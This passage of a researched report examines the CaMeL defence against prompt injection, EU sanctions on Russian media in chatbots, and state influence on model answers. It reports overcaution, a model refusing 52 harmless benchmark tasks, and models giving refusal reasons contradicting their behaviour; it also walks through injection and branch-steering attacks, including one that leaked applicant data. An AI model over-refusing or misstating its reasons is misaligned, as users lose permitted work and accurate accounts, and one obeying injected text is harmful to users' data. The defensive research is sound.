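CaMeL therefore labels every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. A value that depends on other values inherits their labels. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy and allows or denies the action. A policy might allow passport scans to be sent only to addresses the user typed. The attacker's address came from a web page, so the interpreter would refuse to send the e-mail. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) uses an altered recipient address as its example of what these checks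 catch.

The same policy would block the hotel's real address, which also came from a web page. The interpreter can use the labels to determine where an address came from, but not whether it belongs to the hotel. The traveller would have to check the address and enter it herself.

### What CaMeL costs

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a benchmark that combines planted attacks with 97 ordinary tasks in areas such as banking, travel and office work. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, quote a published result in which GPT-4o solved 53.6% of the tasks with CaMeL. In their own run, it solved 83.0% without any defence. The figures come from different experiments, so the gap is approximate.

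In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) provide a more recent comparison under the same conditions. They adapted AgentDojo so that several agents share each task, and tested each model on 949 combinations of task and attack.

| Model | Tasks solved without CaMeL | Tasks solved with CaMeL | Attacks that worked without CaMeL | Attacks that worked with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
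| Claude Fable 5 (excluding refusals) | 91.1% | 84.4% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 2.1% | 0.0% |

CaMeL made GPT-4.1 much more secure but halved the number of tasks it could complete. GPT-5.5's task completion rate fell by 13 percentage points with no measurable gain in security, because it had already resisted every attack. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 is immune, since stronger attacks written for a particular model might still work. Developers using a capable model therefore have to choose between accepting a low risk that nobody can bound and using CaMeL, which offers a guarantee but leaves the model able to complete fewer tasks.

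Fable 5's row leaves out 52 of the 97 tasks, which the model refused even though they were harmless and contained no attack. The model still solved 69% of all 97 tasks without CaMeL, so it probably refused some of the 52 in only some of the tests. Peters-Gill and colleagues suspect that it detected a prompt-injection benchmark and became more likely to refuse. If models behave like this outside benchmarks, relying on their refusals for protection could leave more of users' tasks undone than using CaMeL does.

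These experiments also ran without security policies, so they don't show how much the policies reduce task success. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that turning the policies on halved CaMeL's success on AgentDojo's banking tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defence, tested an adapted version of CaMeL. None of the 629 attacks on this version succeeded, but it solved only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw solved 59.

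CaMeL also needs more computation. Debenedetti and colleagues report in their original paper that the median task took about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens with CaMeL.

Most of the lost tasks fail because the planner must write the plan before the agent has seen any results. If all three hotels are full, an ordinary agent can look for a fourth, but CaMeL can do so only if the plan allowed for it. Planning is harder for agents that work through a screen, because pop-ups and changed layouts are difficult to predict. On such work, Foerster and colleagues built a version of CaMeL that retained up to 57% of a leading model's performance, using 1.88 times as many tokens. The 57% figure allows five attempts at each task, and the first attempt alone achieved 28%.

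Some common requests don't fit CaMeL's design. If the traveller says "do whatever the hotel's check-in page asks", the agent has to take its instructions from the page. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeed much more often on requests of this sort, so CaMeL excludes some of the most dangerous tasks.

*Twin Agent* (2026) describes a looser arrangement in which one agent explores untrusted material and passes short hints to a second agent, which takes the actions. Developers can adjust how much the hints may contain. The design kept much of the original agent's usefulness and greatly reduced successful attacks, but it offers no formal guarantee because a short hint could still carry an instruction.

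### Gaps in the guarantee

CaMeL's guarantee holds only as far as its interpreter tracks the data. Garby and colleagues found that the interpreter can miss information revealed when a program skips a step. Suppose a program marks an account "not rich" and removes the mark only if the balance exceeds some amount. If the mark remains, it reveals that the balance is not above that amount, but the interpreter may still label the mark as public. They also found that CaMeL's retries of failed plans could leak a secret one bit at a time, because each refusal reveals a little about the data behind it. They built an alternative whose tracking they proved sound, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

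CaMeL can also fail when agents pass work to one another. In a demonstration by Peters-Gill and colleagues, every agent ran CaMeL, and a user asked them to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. An attacker had hidden an instruction in the applicant database to send a copy to an outside address. The first two agents treated the database text as untrusted. But the coordinating agent then put the summary into its request to a third agent, whose planner treated the whole request as coming from its user and e-mailed the data to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels, after which none of the attacks in their benchmark worked.

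### Obeying a page and believing it

An agent obeys a page when it carries out an instruction written there, and believes a page when it treats a claim there as true. CaMeL prevents an agent from obeying a page but not from believing it. Suppose the Brisa's owner gives up on hidden instructions and posts forty reviews saying that the Alba has bedbugs. The reader reports that the Brisa has the best reviews, the labels pass the interpreter's checks, and the agent books the Brisa, even though every part of the system has worked as designed.

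Foerster and colleagues call a related attack "branch steering". An agent's plan may include a step for closing cookie notices, and an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice can get the agent to click it. The attacker gives the agent a false reason to follow one part of its plan, without adding anything to the plan. The researchers tried comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and using a second model as a check, but attacks still got past both defenses. Stricter checks also flagged more harmless pages.

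Labels could help a little against false reviews. The agent could tell the traveller that its choice depends on forty reviews posted in the same week, or count near-identical reviews as one. But someone has to decide what makes a review suspicious, and the owner can spread the next forty over a year and vary the wording. Chatbots face the same problem of judgement when search results contain planted falsehoods.

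Restricting the agent's authority still limits the damage when the agent acts on a false belief. The traveller named three hotels and a maximum of €300, so at worst the fake reviews lead the agent to spend €300 of her money on a disappointing weekend. She gets that protection without needing a list of approved review sites.

When a user only wants an answer, the AI needs no authority to act that developers could restrict. A chatbot with no tools, payment card or access to e-mail can still falsely tell someone that Ukraine staged the killings in Bucha, and the harm comes from what that person then believes or does. Developers can try to improve how the chatbot weighs evidence, or restrict which sources it reads.

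## Who decides which sources an AI may use?

Developers, governments, rating organisations and publishers all influence which sources an AI may use. For most questions, ranking a suspect source lower and telling users who runs it probably protects them about as well as blocking it, and lets them learn more. European Union law nevertheless bans companies from distributing content from some Russian outlets. The ban very likely covers chatbots, but most of them still provide this content when asked.

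### Five ways to handle a suspect source

RT, the Russian state broadcaster, publishes some of its material under its own name. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue shows one example, an article from RT's German site headlined "What really happened in Bucha? What Western media is not asking." A developer could handle this article in five ways.

| Treatment | What the chatbot does | What a user can still learn |
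|---|---|---|
| Exclude it from training | Learns nothing from the article, but may find it in a search | RT's argument, if the chatbot searches or has read about it elsewhere |
| Block it in retrieval | Cannot open the article or link to it | What others write about RT's argument, but rarely RT's own words |
| Rank it lower | Uses it when better sources are lacking or the user asks for it | RT's argument and words, usually only on request |
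| Cite it with a label | Uses it, and says that the Russian state controls RT | The argument, the words and who is behind them |
| Treat it like any other source | Uses it whenever a search returns it | The argument and the words, but perhaps not who is behind them |

Excluding a source from training is the hardest choice to notice and reverse. A model trained without propaganda might also be worse at recognising it, although fact-checks in the training data can describe the same claims.

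Blocking a source during retrieval is easier to undo, but blocking RT's web address doesn't block copies on other sites. A developer could instead allow only approved sources. DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) reports that Ukrainian civil society groups publish "white lists" of accurate media, while government bodies list media with clear ties to the Kremlin. Restricting a chatbot to a white list would avoid most sites that carry copies, but would exclude every honest outlet that nobody had reviewed.

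Ranking a source lower does little in a data void, where no better source exists to rank above it. A label still helps there if someone has identified the source correctly and the user reads the label, so the two measures work well together.

### What the EU forbids

The EU banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik shortly after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and later banned others. The rule, which the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber)* (2026) quotes, forbids "operators" to broadcast any content by the listed outlets, or to "enable, facilitate or otherwise contribute to" broadcasting it. The EU's stated reason is that Russia's leadership controls these outlets and uses them to support the war, which threatens public order and security in the EU.

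The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) interprets "broadcast" broadly, to include distributing news items and short video extracts online. The ban applies to search engines and social media as well as television companies, but the guidance doesn't mention chatbots.

In July 2026, the EU's Court of Justice also interpreted "operator" broadly. German prosecutors had accused three people of posting RT videos four times in 2023 on a blog that was free to read and took donations. The court held that an operator is anyone "directly or indirectly responsible" for making the content available to the public, whether or not the activity is economic. Global Sanctions' *European Court of Justice interprets 'operator' in Russia Reg 833 broadcast prohibition* (2026) points out that this departs from the Commission's earlier guidance, which had covered only commercial or professional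 activity. The Commission changed its guidance two weeks later. In Germany, breaking the ban is punishable by three months to five years in prison.

Under this definition, a company whose chatbot gives the public RT's headlines and excerpts is very likely an operator. Links alone may be enough, since the European Commission told companies in an informal, non-binding message that the ban covers internet search services. The law is less clear about a chatbot that paraphrases an RT claim, perhaps one taken from another website. A court would have to decide whether the paraphrase is still RT's content.

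The Commission accepts that journalists may use extracts objectively to show readers what kind of information the banned outlets provide, as long as this isn't a way around the ban. The same reasoning could cover a chatbot that quotes RT to explain how Russia presents the killings in Bucha, but the case would be much weaker for one that produces a daily digest of RT.

A separate EU rule freezes the assets of listed people and organisations. The Commission argues that publishing their content can break this rule even if nobody pays for it, because the publicity can help them earn money.

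### What chatbots do with Russian sources

In *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), ISD tested how often chatbots cite Russian sources to people in the EU. ISD put 15 questions in each of five languages to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, for a total of 300 queries. About 18% of the answers cited a source that ISD attributed to the Russian state. The rate was 11% for neutral questions, 18% for biased ones and 24% for "malicious" ones, which demanded sources to support a fixed opinion.

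ISD's category includes many sanctioned outlets but also official government channels, so the 18% is not a count of sanctions breaches. Gemini, for example, cited a report by Russia's foreign ministry. A chatbot can reasonably cite such a report for the Russian government's position.

The 11% is more worrying than the 24% because people who ask neutral questions haven't asked for Russia's view. Some of the malicious questions began "I'm a journalist conducting research", and one of these was a request for a list of war crimes committed by Ukrainians. A real journalist might well make the same request, and a Russian source could belong in the answer if the chatbot explained what the source was.

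When asked that question in Italian, Spanish and German, ChatGPT cited an RT article that an obscure Azerbaijani website had reposted, and placed the article among verified sources. Blocking RT's own site would not have prevented this. Grok raised a similar problem by citing posts on X from RT journalists and from influencers who often amplify RT.

A label would have been especially useful for the Foundation to Battle Injustice. Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, reports that it poses as a human rights group. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Russian paramilitary Wagner Group, founded it, and both the EU and the United States have sanctioned it. The British think tank Demos took 50 claims from ten of the foundation's articles and used them to write prompts for five companies' models in English, German and French.

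In 52% of the answers, the models rejected or debunked the claim in some way. In 16.6%, they endorsed it, repeated it uncritically or presented the foundation's reporting as a legitimate part of the debate. GPT-4.1 Mini, for example, cited the foundation as evidence that processed human meat was being sent to Ukrainian warehouses and shops. In 30.9%, the models discussed the topic but didn't mention that a sanctioned source was involved. A label would give those users the missing fact, since the foundation mainly deceives people about what it is.

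Demos based its prompts on the propaganda, so these percentages don't show what happens with ordinary questions. OpenAI objected that Demos had tested an older model, since retired, that only developers could use.

In June and August 2026, Reporters Without Borders (RSF), a press freedom organisation, asked chatbots for material from the banned outlets by name. RSF ran the tests from France and asked seven chatbots about six outlets, according to Aristegui Noticias' *Chatbots de IA sortean sanciones de la UE a medios rusos* (2026). ChatGPT, Claude and Grok produced full press reviews. The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) reports that these included links and verbatim excerpts, and that the chatbots didn't consistently mention the sanctions. Some chatbots supplied the material even after opening web pages that said the outlets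 were under sanctions, according to Euronews' *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds* (2026).

Gemini at first refused to give links but offered a summary, then complied without objection in a later conversation. Mistral's chatbot, Vibe, could not open RT or Sputnik directly, but it found Sputnik's articles on the Russian social network VKontakte and RT's through an application connected to Telegram. Meta AI was the only chatbot that refused every time.

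RSF argues that Meta AI proves compliance is possible, and wants the EU to investigate OpenAI and start proceedings over the other chatbots. Meta AI's refusals show only that a chatbot can recognise a request for RT by name. Recognising an RT article on an Azerbaijani website is a much harder task.

RSF's test also has little to do with manipulation. Someone who asks for RT's headlines knows where they come from, so refusing withholds a source without correcting any deception about who wrote it. The EU could reply that the ban is meant to deprive RT of an audience, including people who know what RT is and believe it anyway. But then the ban is a restriction on a publisher, and the EU has to answer the UN Human Rights Committee's objection to generic bans on whole sites. The EU maintains that the ban is consistent with freedom of expression.

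### Removing a source or explaining it

ISD's study advised companies to "blacklist or contextualise" Russian state sources. These are very different policies, and its author seems to see value in both. *Popular chatbots are citing Russian state propaganda* (ISD, 2025) quotes Maristany de las Casas telling WIRED that "it's not only an issue of removal". Chatbots could also help users understand why the EU has sanctioned an outlet.

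Adding context is the better policy for researchers and journalists, who often need the propaganda itself. A reporter who wants to know how RT's account of Bucha changed over time needs the headlines, dates and exact words. A chatbot that can't open RT can only offer other people's summaries. The block wouldn't keep a determined reader from RT either. ISD found that the sanctioned outlets were still largely accessible in the EU three years after the first restrictions.

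For other users, context works only if it comes early and is specific. If a claim comes from a Russian state broadcaster and independent investigators reject it, saying so before the claim would help much more than noting at the end of a long answer that "some sources may be biased." This takes extra work, however, and the chatbot has to get both facts right.

A label probably doesn't satisfy EU law, because the Commission's guidance contains no general exemption for labelled content. A developer who followed ISD's more open suggestion could therefore break the law. ISD had asked the Commission to explain how the sanctions apply to chatbots that cite banned outlets, but the July 2026 guidance doesn't explain this.

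ISD also proposed that AI companies build a shared list of state-attributed sources, including covert ones. Small companies could then recognise fronts they would never have found themselves. But if every company blocked the sites on the list, one mistake could remove an honest publisher from every chatbot. The risk would be much smaller if companies used the list only to label sources, published it and let publishers appeal.

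### Estonia's test for propaganda

Governments can also influence how an AI treats a source by deciding what counts as a good answer. In June 2026, the Institute of the Estonian Language published a benchmark of how well models resist Russian propaganda. The benchmark tested 60 models with 75 questions in three languages, according to The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* The questions covered 14 propaganda narratives and used neutral, biased and manipulative wording. An AI judge, Claude Opus 4.5, scored each answer from 1 to 5, with 1 meaning the model repeated Russian talking points. Disinformation experts from Propastop validated the judge.

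Anthropic's models took the top places, and Mistral's finished in the bottom third. Because the judge is also an Anthropic model, it may have favoured answers that resembled its own. This probably doesn't explain the whole result, since Claude also did well in NewsGuard's audit of August 2025 and in Greene and Shapiro's much larger test. Mistral also did poorly in a NewsGuard study, where its chatbot repeated false claims almost 37% of the time.

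The models had no web access during the test. The benchmark therefore measures what they learned in training and doesn't show whether they would choose good sources in a search.

A model earns a top score for rejecting Russian talking points, which is not quite the same as judging evidence well. Suppose Russian state media accurately report a corruption case in Ukraine. A model that denies the case because Russia is promoting it would look resistant to propaganda, but it would be wrong. If every narrative in a test is false, a model that contradicts whatever Russia says can score as well as a careful one.

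Another government could easily build the same test for the opposite purpose. It would need a list of "hostile narratives", some questions and an AI judge that its own experts had approved. If the list included the statement that Russian troops killed civilians in Bucha, a model would get the best score by denying a real atrocity. Someone who saw only the ranking could not tell that the test had rewarded this denial.

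Estonia's test uses the same method as this imaginary one, but it is better because the evidence supports its side on matters such as Bucha. Its designers could make the method harder to abuse by including true claims that favour Russia and false claims that favour Ukraine, so that a model could score well only by following the evidence. Publishing the questions with the evidence for each expected answer, and using judges from several companies, would help outsiders check the results. These precautions would matter more if governments began to choose models by their scores, because developers would then have a reason to train for the test.

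### Which outlets count as propaganda?

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), an American think tank, obtained a much higher figure than ISD. FDD's *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026) reports that "state-aligned propaganda" appeared in 57% of responses from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. FDD asked roughly 180 questions on Gaza, Ukraine and Taiwan in October and November 2025, and ended each with "Cite your sources."

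The result depends heavily on Al Jazeera, which the chatbots cited for 52% of the questions. FDD counts Al Jazeera as propaganda because Qatar's government provides most of its money, members of the ruling family run it, and Qatar restricts the press. The BBC also receives state funding, but FDD doesn't count it as propaganda because it considers it editorially independent. Editorial independence is a sensible criterion, but people disagree about which outlets have it.

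FDD doesn't give the headline figure without Al Jazeera, but its other figures allow a rough range. It lists 171 prompts, which would produce 513 answers if all three chatbots received each one. Al Jazeera received 228 citations, so at most 228 answers, or 44%, could have cited it. Not counting those answers would lower the headline figure from 57% to 13%, but some of them may also have cited other sources on the list, so the figure without Al Jazeera would be somewhere between 13% and 57%.

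Other entries on the list also raise the figure. FDD includes Iran's Press TV and the Pravda network, but also the South China Morning Post, Singapore's Channel News Asia, the Kremlin's website, several Chinese embassies and the constitution of the People's Republic of China. In one question, FDD asks how Russia justifies its invasion. The Kremlin's website is an excellent source for that, but FDD counts citing it as citing propaganda.

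Some of FDD's findings don't depend on these disputed entries. When asked for the latest casualty figures in Ukraine, Claude cited Pravda, which did not appear in the first 100 results of a Google search for the same question. Pravda and the Russian news agency TASS appeared for 20% of the neutral questions about Ukraine. These are much better reasons for concern than a citation of Al Jazeera on the Taiwan Strait, a topic on which Qatar has no obvious reason to mislead anyone.

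FDD also found that Pravda appeared only about a fifth as often when it used the developer interface (API) instead of the ordinary chat page. Studies that collect answers automatically through an API may therefore underestimate how often ordinary users see it.

FDD's recommendations are milder than the EU's ban. FDD wants AI companies to make their own lists of state-aligned media, rank those outlets lower when independent sources exist, and label them. It suggests classifying outlets by ownership, editorial independence and press freedom in their home country, with help from regional experts. Judging outlets by their country's press freedom could be unfair to an independent newspaper working under a repressive government. Leaving the classification to a chatbot would not solve the problem, since Claude missed Press TV when FDD asked it to pick out the state-aligned outlets.

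Private raters face political objections too. NewsGuard scores news sites for reliability, and some American conservatives accuse it of bias against outlets on the right. In November 2024, Brendan Carr, soon to become chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, wrote to large technology companies about their use of NewsGuard and called it part of a "censorship cartel". NewsGuard replies that its criteria are apolitical. A developer can answer a complaint about bias by comparing several raters or showing users the reasons for a score. Pressure from an official is harder to handle because it can push every company away from the same rater at once, regardless of the quality of its ratings.

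### Publishers that keep AI out

Publishers decide which sources an AI can use when they block AI crawlers from their sites, usually with a file called robots.txt that tells automated visitors which pages to avoid. FDD cites a study by the public relations firm BuzzStream, which found that 71% of major news sites block AI systems from fetching pages for their answers, not just for training. Many publishers object that AI companies use their work without paying. State media depend less on income from readers, so they have less reason to block crawlers. FDD notes that Al Jazeera leaves its site open to the main search bots.

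The audit of six chatbots that Stanford HAI describes is good evidence that blocking crawlers changes what chatbots cite. The researchers wrote their questions from BBC stories published the same day, so the BBC was an obvious source for the answers. Grok 4 cited it in 28.5% of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in 0.0%. The BBC enforces its crawler rules and has threatened legal action against companies that ignore them. The researchers think the difference almost certainly reflects these rules and licensing as much as search quality.

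Gemini 3 Flash cited the BBC in only 6.9% of its answers and still got 95.6% of the multiple-choice questions right. Other sources often contain the same facts, so this doesn't show that chatbots replace the BBC with propaganda. The substitutes were worse for questions in Hindi, where average accuracy was 79.3%. One question asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC's Hindi article gave 7%, but a model found an English-language industry site with a different figure and answered 10%. Such mistakes seem to come more from poor indexing of Hindi news than from blocking, but a propagandist can try to exploit the same kind of gap.

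Blocking crawlers doesn't always keep a publisher's work out of chatbots' answers. Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They're All Bad at Citing News* found that several chatbots seemed to ignore publishers' crawler rules, and that some cited copied or syndicated versions of articles. A publisher may therefore lose the link and the credit while a chatbot still uses its reporting. The study also found that licensing deals didn't guarantee accurate citations.

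FDD argues that paywalls and blocks push chatbots towards state media. This is plausible and would help explain why Wikipedia, which anyone can read, was the most-cited source in both FDD's study and the Stanford audit. But being open isn't enough to get cited. The Pravda network is open and enormous, yet ISD found only two links to it in 300 answers.

A chatbot's search engine also affects which sources it cites. EU DisinfoLab's *AI Disinfo Hub* describes a test in which Claude cited Pravda sites several times and relied less on journalism than ChatGPT did. That could be because Claude obeys more publishers' blocks, but FDD notes that Claude also uses a different search engine, Brave. A better test would compare one chatbot's citations before and after a group of newspapers change their crawler rules.

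Publishers could let AI systems fetch their articles to answer questions without letting companies train on them, and AI companies could pay for that access. Users would gain reliable sources without losing any others. But the companies would probably pay large newspapers first. A small-town paper with nothing to bargain with might remain unavailable to AI systems, even though they could still use a fake newspaper for the same town.

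## Do AI models already spread government censorship?

AI models already spread government censorship to some extent. Chatbots made in the United States give more favourable answers about authoritarian governments when people ask in those countries' languages, probably in part because the chatbots learned from state-controlled news. Several also refuse requests to criticise authoritarian leaders more often than requests to criticise democratic ones, and nobody outside the companies knows why.

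Neither effect requires anyone to target AI. A government that scripts its newspapers to influence its own citizens also changes the text that developers later collect from the web, as do its censors when they remove articles that contradict the script. Training on whatever the web contains is therefore not a neutral choice.

### From state newspapers to chatbot answers

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, traced this process through six studies, five of them about China. Their co-authors include Margaret Roberts, who divided Chinese censorship into fear, friction and flooding. The researchers looked for state-coordinated media, meaning news text that a government scripts or curates, whichever outlet prints it. They had about 530,000 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to central government scripts, and about 199,000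 articles from an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought.

They first searched for text from the state-coordinated articles in CulturaX, a public training dataset made from web crawls. About 3.1 million of its Chinese-language documents, or 1.64%, shared long sequences of words with those articles. That is 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned Chinese leaders or political institutions, the share was between 3% and 24%, depending on the keyword. This analysis only describes what is in CulturaX, and companies may train their models on different data.

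The second study therefore tested five commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The researchers picked 1,000 distinctive 20-word phrases from state-coordinated media, gave each model the first half of each phrase, and asked for the rest. The models closely reproduced between 3% and almost 10% of the endings, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from other Chinese web pages. This is good evidence that the models had seen such text in training, but it doesn't show that the text changed their answers.

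Only the third study tested the effect of changing a model's training data. The researchers further trained copies of Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta that had been trained on very little Chinese text, on scripted news, other state-controlled news about similar topics, or ordinary Chinese web pages. A copy trained on 6,400 scripted articles gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text also made answers more favourable, but by less. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model described China as a democracy, not an autocracy, while the copy trained on ordinary web pages still described it as an autocracy.

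This experiment shows that training on state-scripted text can make a model's answers more favourable, but it doesn't show how much such text has affected ChatGPT or Claude. The 80% figure measures how often an answer was more favourable, not by how much. Llama was also trained on the scripted articles last, and recent training tends to have more influence, whereas a commercial model is trained on them among billions of other pages.

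In the fourth study, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in English and Chinese. They translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare each pair without knowing which was which. The assistants found the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China in 75.3% of comparisons. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance. With AI models as judges, the same pattern appeared in GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and two Claude models, at rates from 69% to 88%. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) gives an example from the team's work. When asked whether China is a democracy, ChatGPT answered in English that it isn't generally considered one, and in Chinese that this depends on the definition.

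Because the researchers changed only the language, they can attribute the difference to it. The reason for the effect is less certain. People who write in Chinese may be more positive about China even when they aren't repeating government messages, and the studies can't fully separate their influence from the state's. The comparison also measures favourability, not accuracy, so it can't show whether the Chinese answers are too kind or the English ones too harsh.

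The fifth study found the same difference with questions that people had asked ChatGPT or posted on two Chinese question-and-answer sites. These questions all mentioned Xi Jinping or the Chinese Communist Party, so they don't show how often users encounter the problem. In a sample of political requests made to ChatGPT in Chinese, half were for school essays or work documents. A slanted answer may therefore end up in text that other people read under the user's name.

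The last study covered 37 other countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language. The less press freedom a country had, the more the models' answers in its language favoured its government, compared with their answers in English. This is a correlation, and countries without a free press differ from others in many ways. But the pattern didn't appear when the researchers asked about the United States or China in the same languages, so the explanation isn't just that some languages sound more positive.

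Waight and colleagues accept that each study has other possible explanations, but argue that state control of the media best explains all six. They seem right about the direction of the effect, but its size in commercial models remains unknown. The team writes in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* that it has no evidence of governments deliberately trying to influence the models. If governments weren't trying, the results show a side effect of censorship and propaganda rather than LLM grooming, though they also give governments a reason to start.

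### The same tests on newer models

The team ran the China audits in 2023 and 2024 and the 37-country audit in early 2025, so the models were old by the time Nature published the paper in May 2026. The team repeated the tests on newer models and put the results on a companion website. *Model Audit* covers nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All nine gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The gap was small for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, but only because its English answers were also strongly favourable.

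The link with press freedom also held for newer models, according to *Cross-National Audit*. In both tests the researchers left out questions that a model refused in either language, which they hadn't done in the original paper. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8% of the questions in the China audit, so its result covers only the other three-quarters.

*Memorization Evidence* reports that newer and larger models complete more of the state-coordinated phrases. Some of that increase may come from a difference in prompts, because the researchers told the newer models to continue the text without commenting on it but gave the older models a simpler prompt. The tests still give no sign that developers have solved the problem since 2023.

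### Protest flyers for ten countries

Governments may also influence which requests a model refuses. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested this with ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The Board reviews Meta's decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram. Meta funds the Board through a trust that the company doesn't control, and Meta had no role in the research. The funding is still relevant because the study compares Meta with its competitors, though Meta's model didn't do especially well.

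The Board chose five countries that punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five places that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). It wrote seven prompts. Two asked for critical material (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick). Three asked for a yes-or-no opinion, such as whether to support a leader, and two asked for a justification of violence or a violent limerick. Each prompt named one of four targets per country, such as the king or the government. The Board sent every version five times, in English from Australia in March 2026, and received 13,524 answers.

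On average, the models refused 14% of requests for critical material about the permissive places and 34% about the restrictive countries. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) reports 45% for China alone. The rates varied widely between models, and the Board's report gives both rates for eight of them.

| Model | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive countries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
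| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

The report contradicts itself about some of these models. A separate table on Taiwan shows Gemini 3 Flash refusing 25% of requests, but the text says it refused none. Reordering the names of six models would make the table match the text, so the rates above are probably right.

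The models' stated reasons for refusing often didn't match their behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to make a flyer against Turkey's President Erdoğan, with the explanation that it wouldn't do so for any political figure, "regardless of country". But it made all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro also cited a general rule against criticising world leaders, which it applied to Xi Jinping in three out of five requests and to Trump in none. The Board warns that a model's explanation is not a reliable account of why it refused. But a user who asked only about Xi would have no reason to doubt the explanation and might conclude that the chatbot was even-handed.

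The main result rests on only two prompts, with the names changed, and a small sample of ten countries. The Board estimates that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for the restrictive countries, but the margin of error runs from about 3 to 27 times. The Board tested the underlying models with the cloud providers' extra filters off, so people using the companies' own chatbots may see different refusal rates. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports that Meta declined to comment on the findings and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google didn't respond.

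### How Chinese models differ

In the Board's study, DeepSeek's models refused about as often as Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. Chinese and American models differ much more on direct questions about Chinese politics. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 such questions to four Chinese and five American models, testing some models in 2023 and the others in 2025. The questions covered protests, dissidents and other subjects that Chinese censors are known to suppress, along with 30 less sensitive topics. When asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused between 10% (ChatGLM) and 60% (BaiChuan) of the questions, and DeepSeek refused about 36%. No American model refused more than 3%.

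Accuracy was also a problem. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model's answer described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who had contributed to nuclear weapons technology. A user who knows nothing about Liu might believe this.

Pan and Xu suspect that Chinese regulation, which requires companies to restrict political content, is an important cause. Models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models, so the language of the training data can't fully explain that gap. The gap also shrank on less sensitive topics. ChatGLM, which came out before China's rules took effect in August 2023, refused least of the Chinese models, though its academic origins might explain that instead.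 Pan and Xu caution that their study is observational and doesn't prove that regulation caused the refusals.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, avoid some of the difficulty by comparing each model with itself. They kept a political request the same and changed only whether it concerned China, a foreign country or an invented place. Chinese models were much more likely to refuse the version about China, which general caution would not explain. Yadav and colleagues likewise found that the Chinese model Qwen 2.5 refused questions sensitive in China but answered ones sensitive in France.

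Liu and colleagues also found that the Chinese models refused requests that could help organise people more often than requests for criticism. This was true even for a peaceful rally in support of the government. Political scientists have found a similar pattern on Chinese social media, where censors tolerate much criticism but remove posts that might lead to collective action. The models were less selective, because they also refused some requests for criticism that would not help organise anyone.

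Missing knowledge doesn't explain all of these refusals. In tests described in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), the Chinese model GLM-Z1 gave detailed and accurate answers to 32 sensitive questions in English, including some about the Tiananmen Square killings. But it refused to answer questions about Tiananmen when they were asked in Chinese, even though it evidently had the facts.

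Some Chinese models now answer more of these questions, but they give the government's view. Axios' *Chinese AI models push pro-China views* (2026) describes two reports that found Chinese models both avoid subjects and promote Beijing-friendly positions. If this continues, counting refusals will make Chinese models look less censored than they are.

### Why would an American model refuse?

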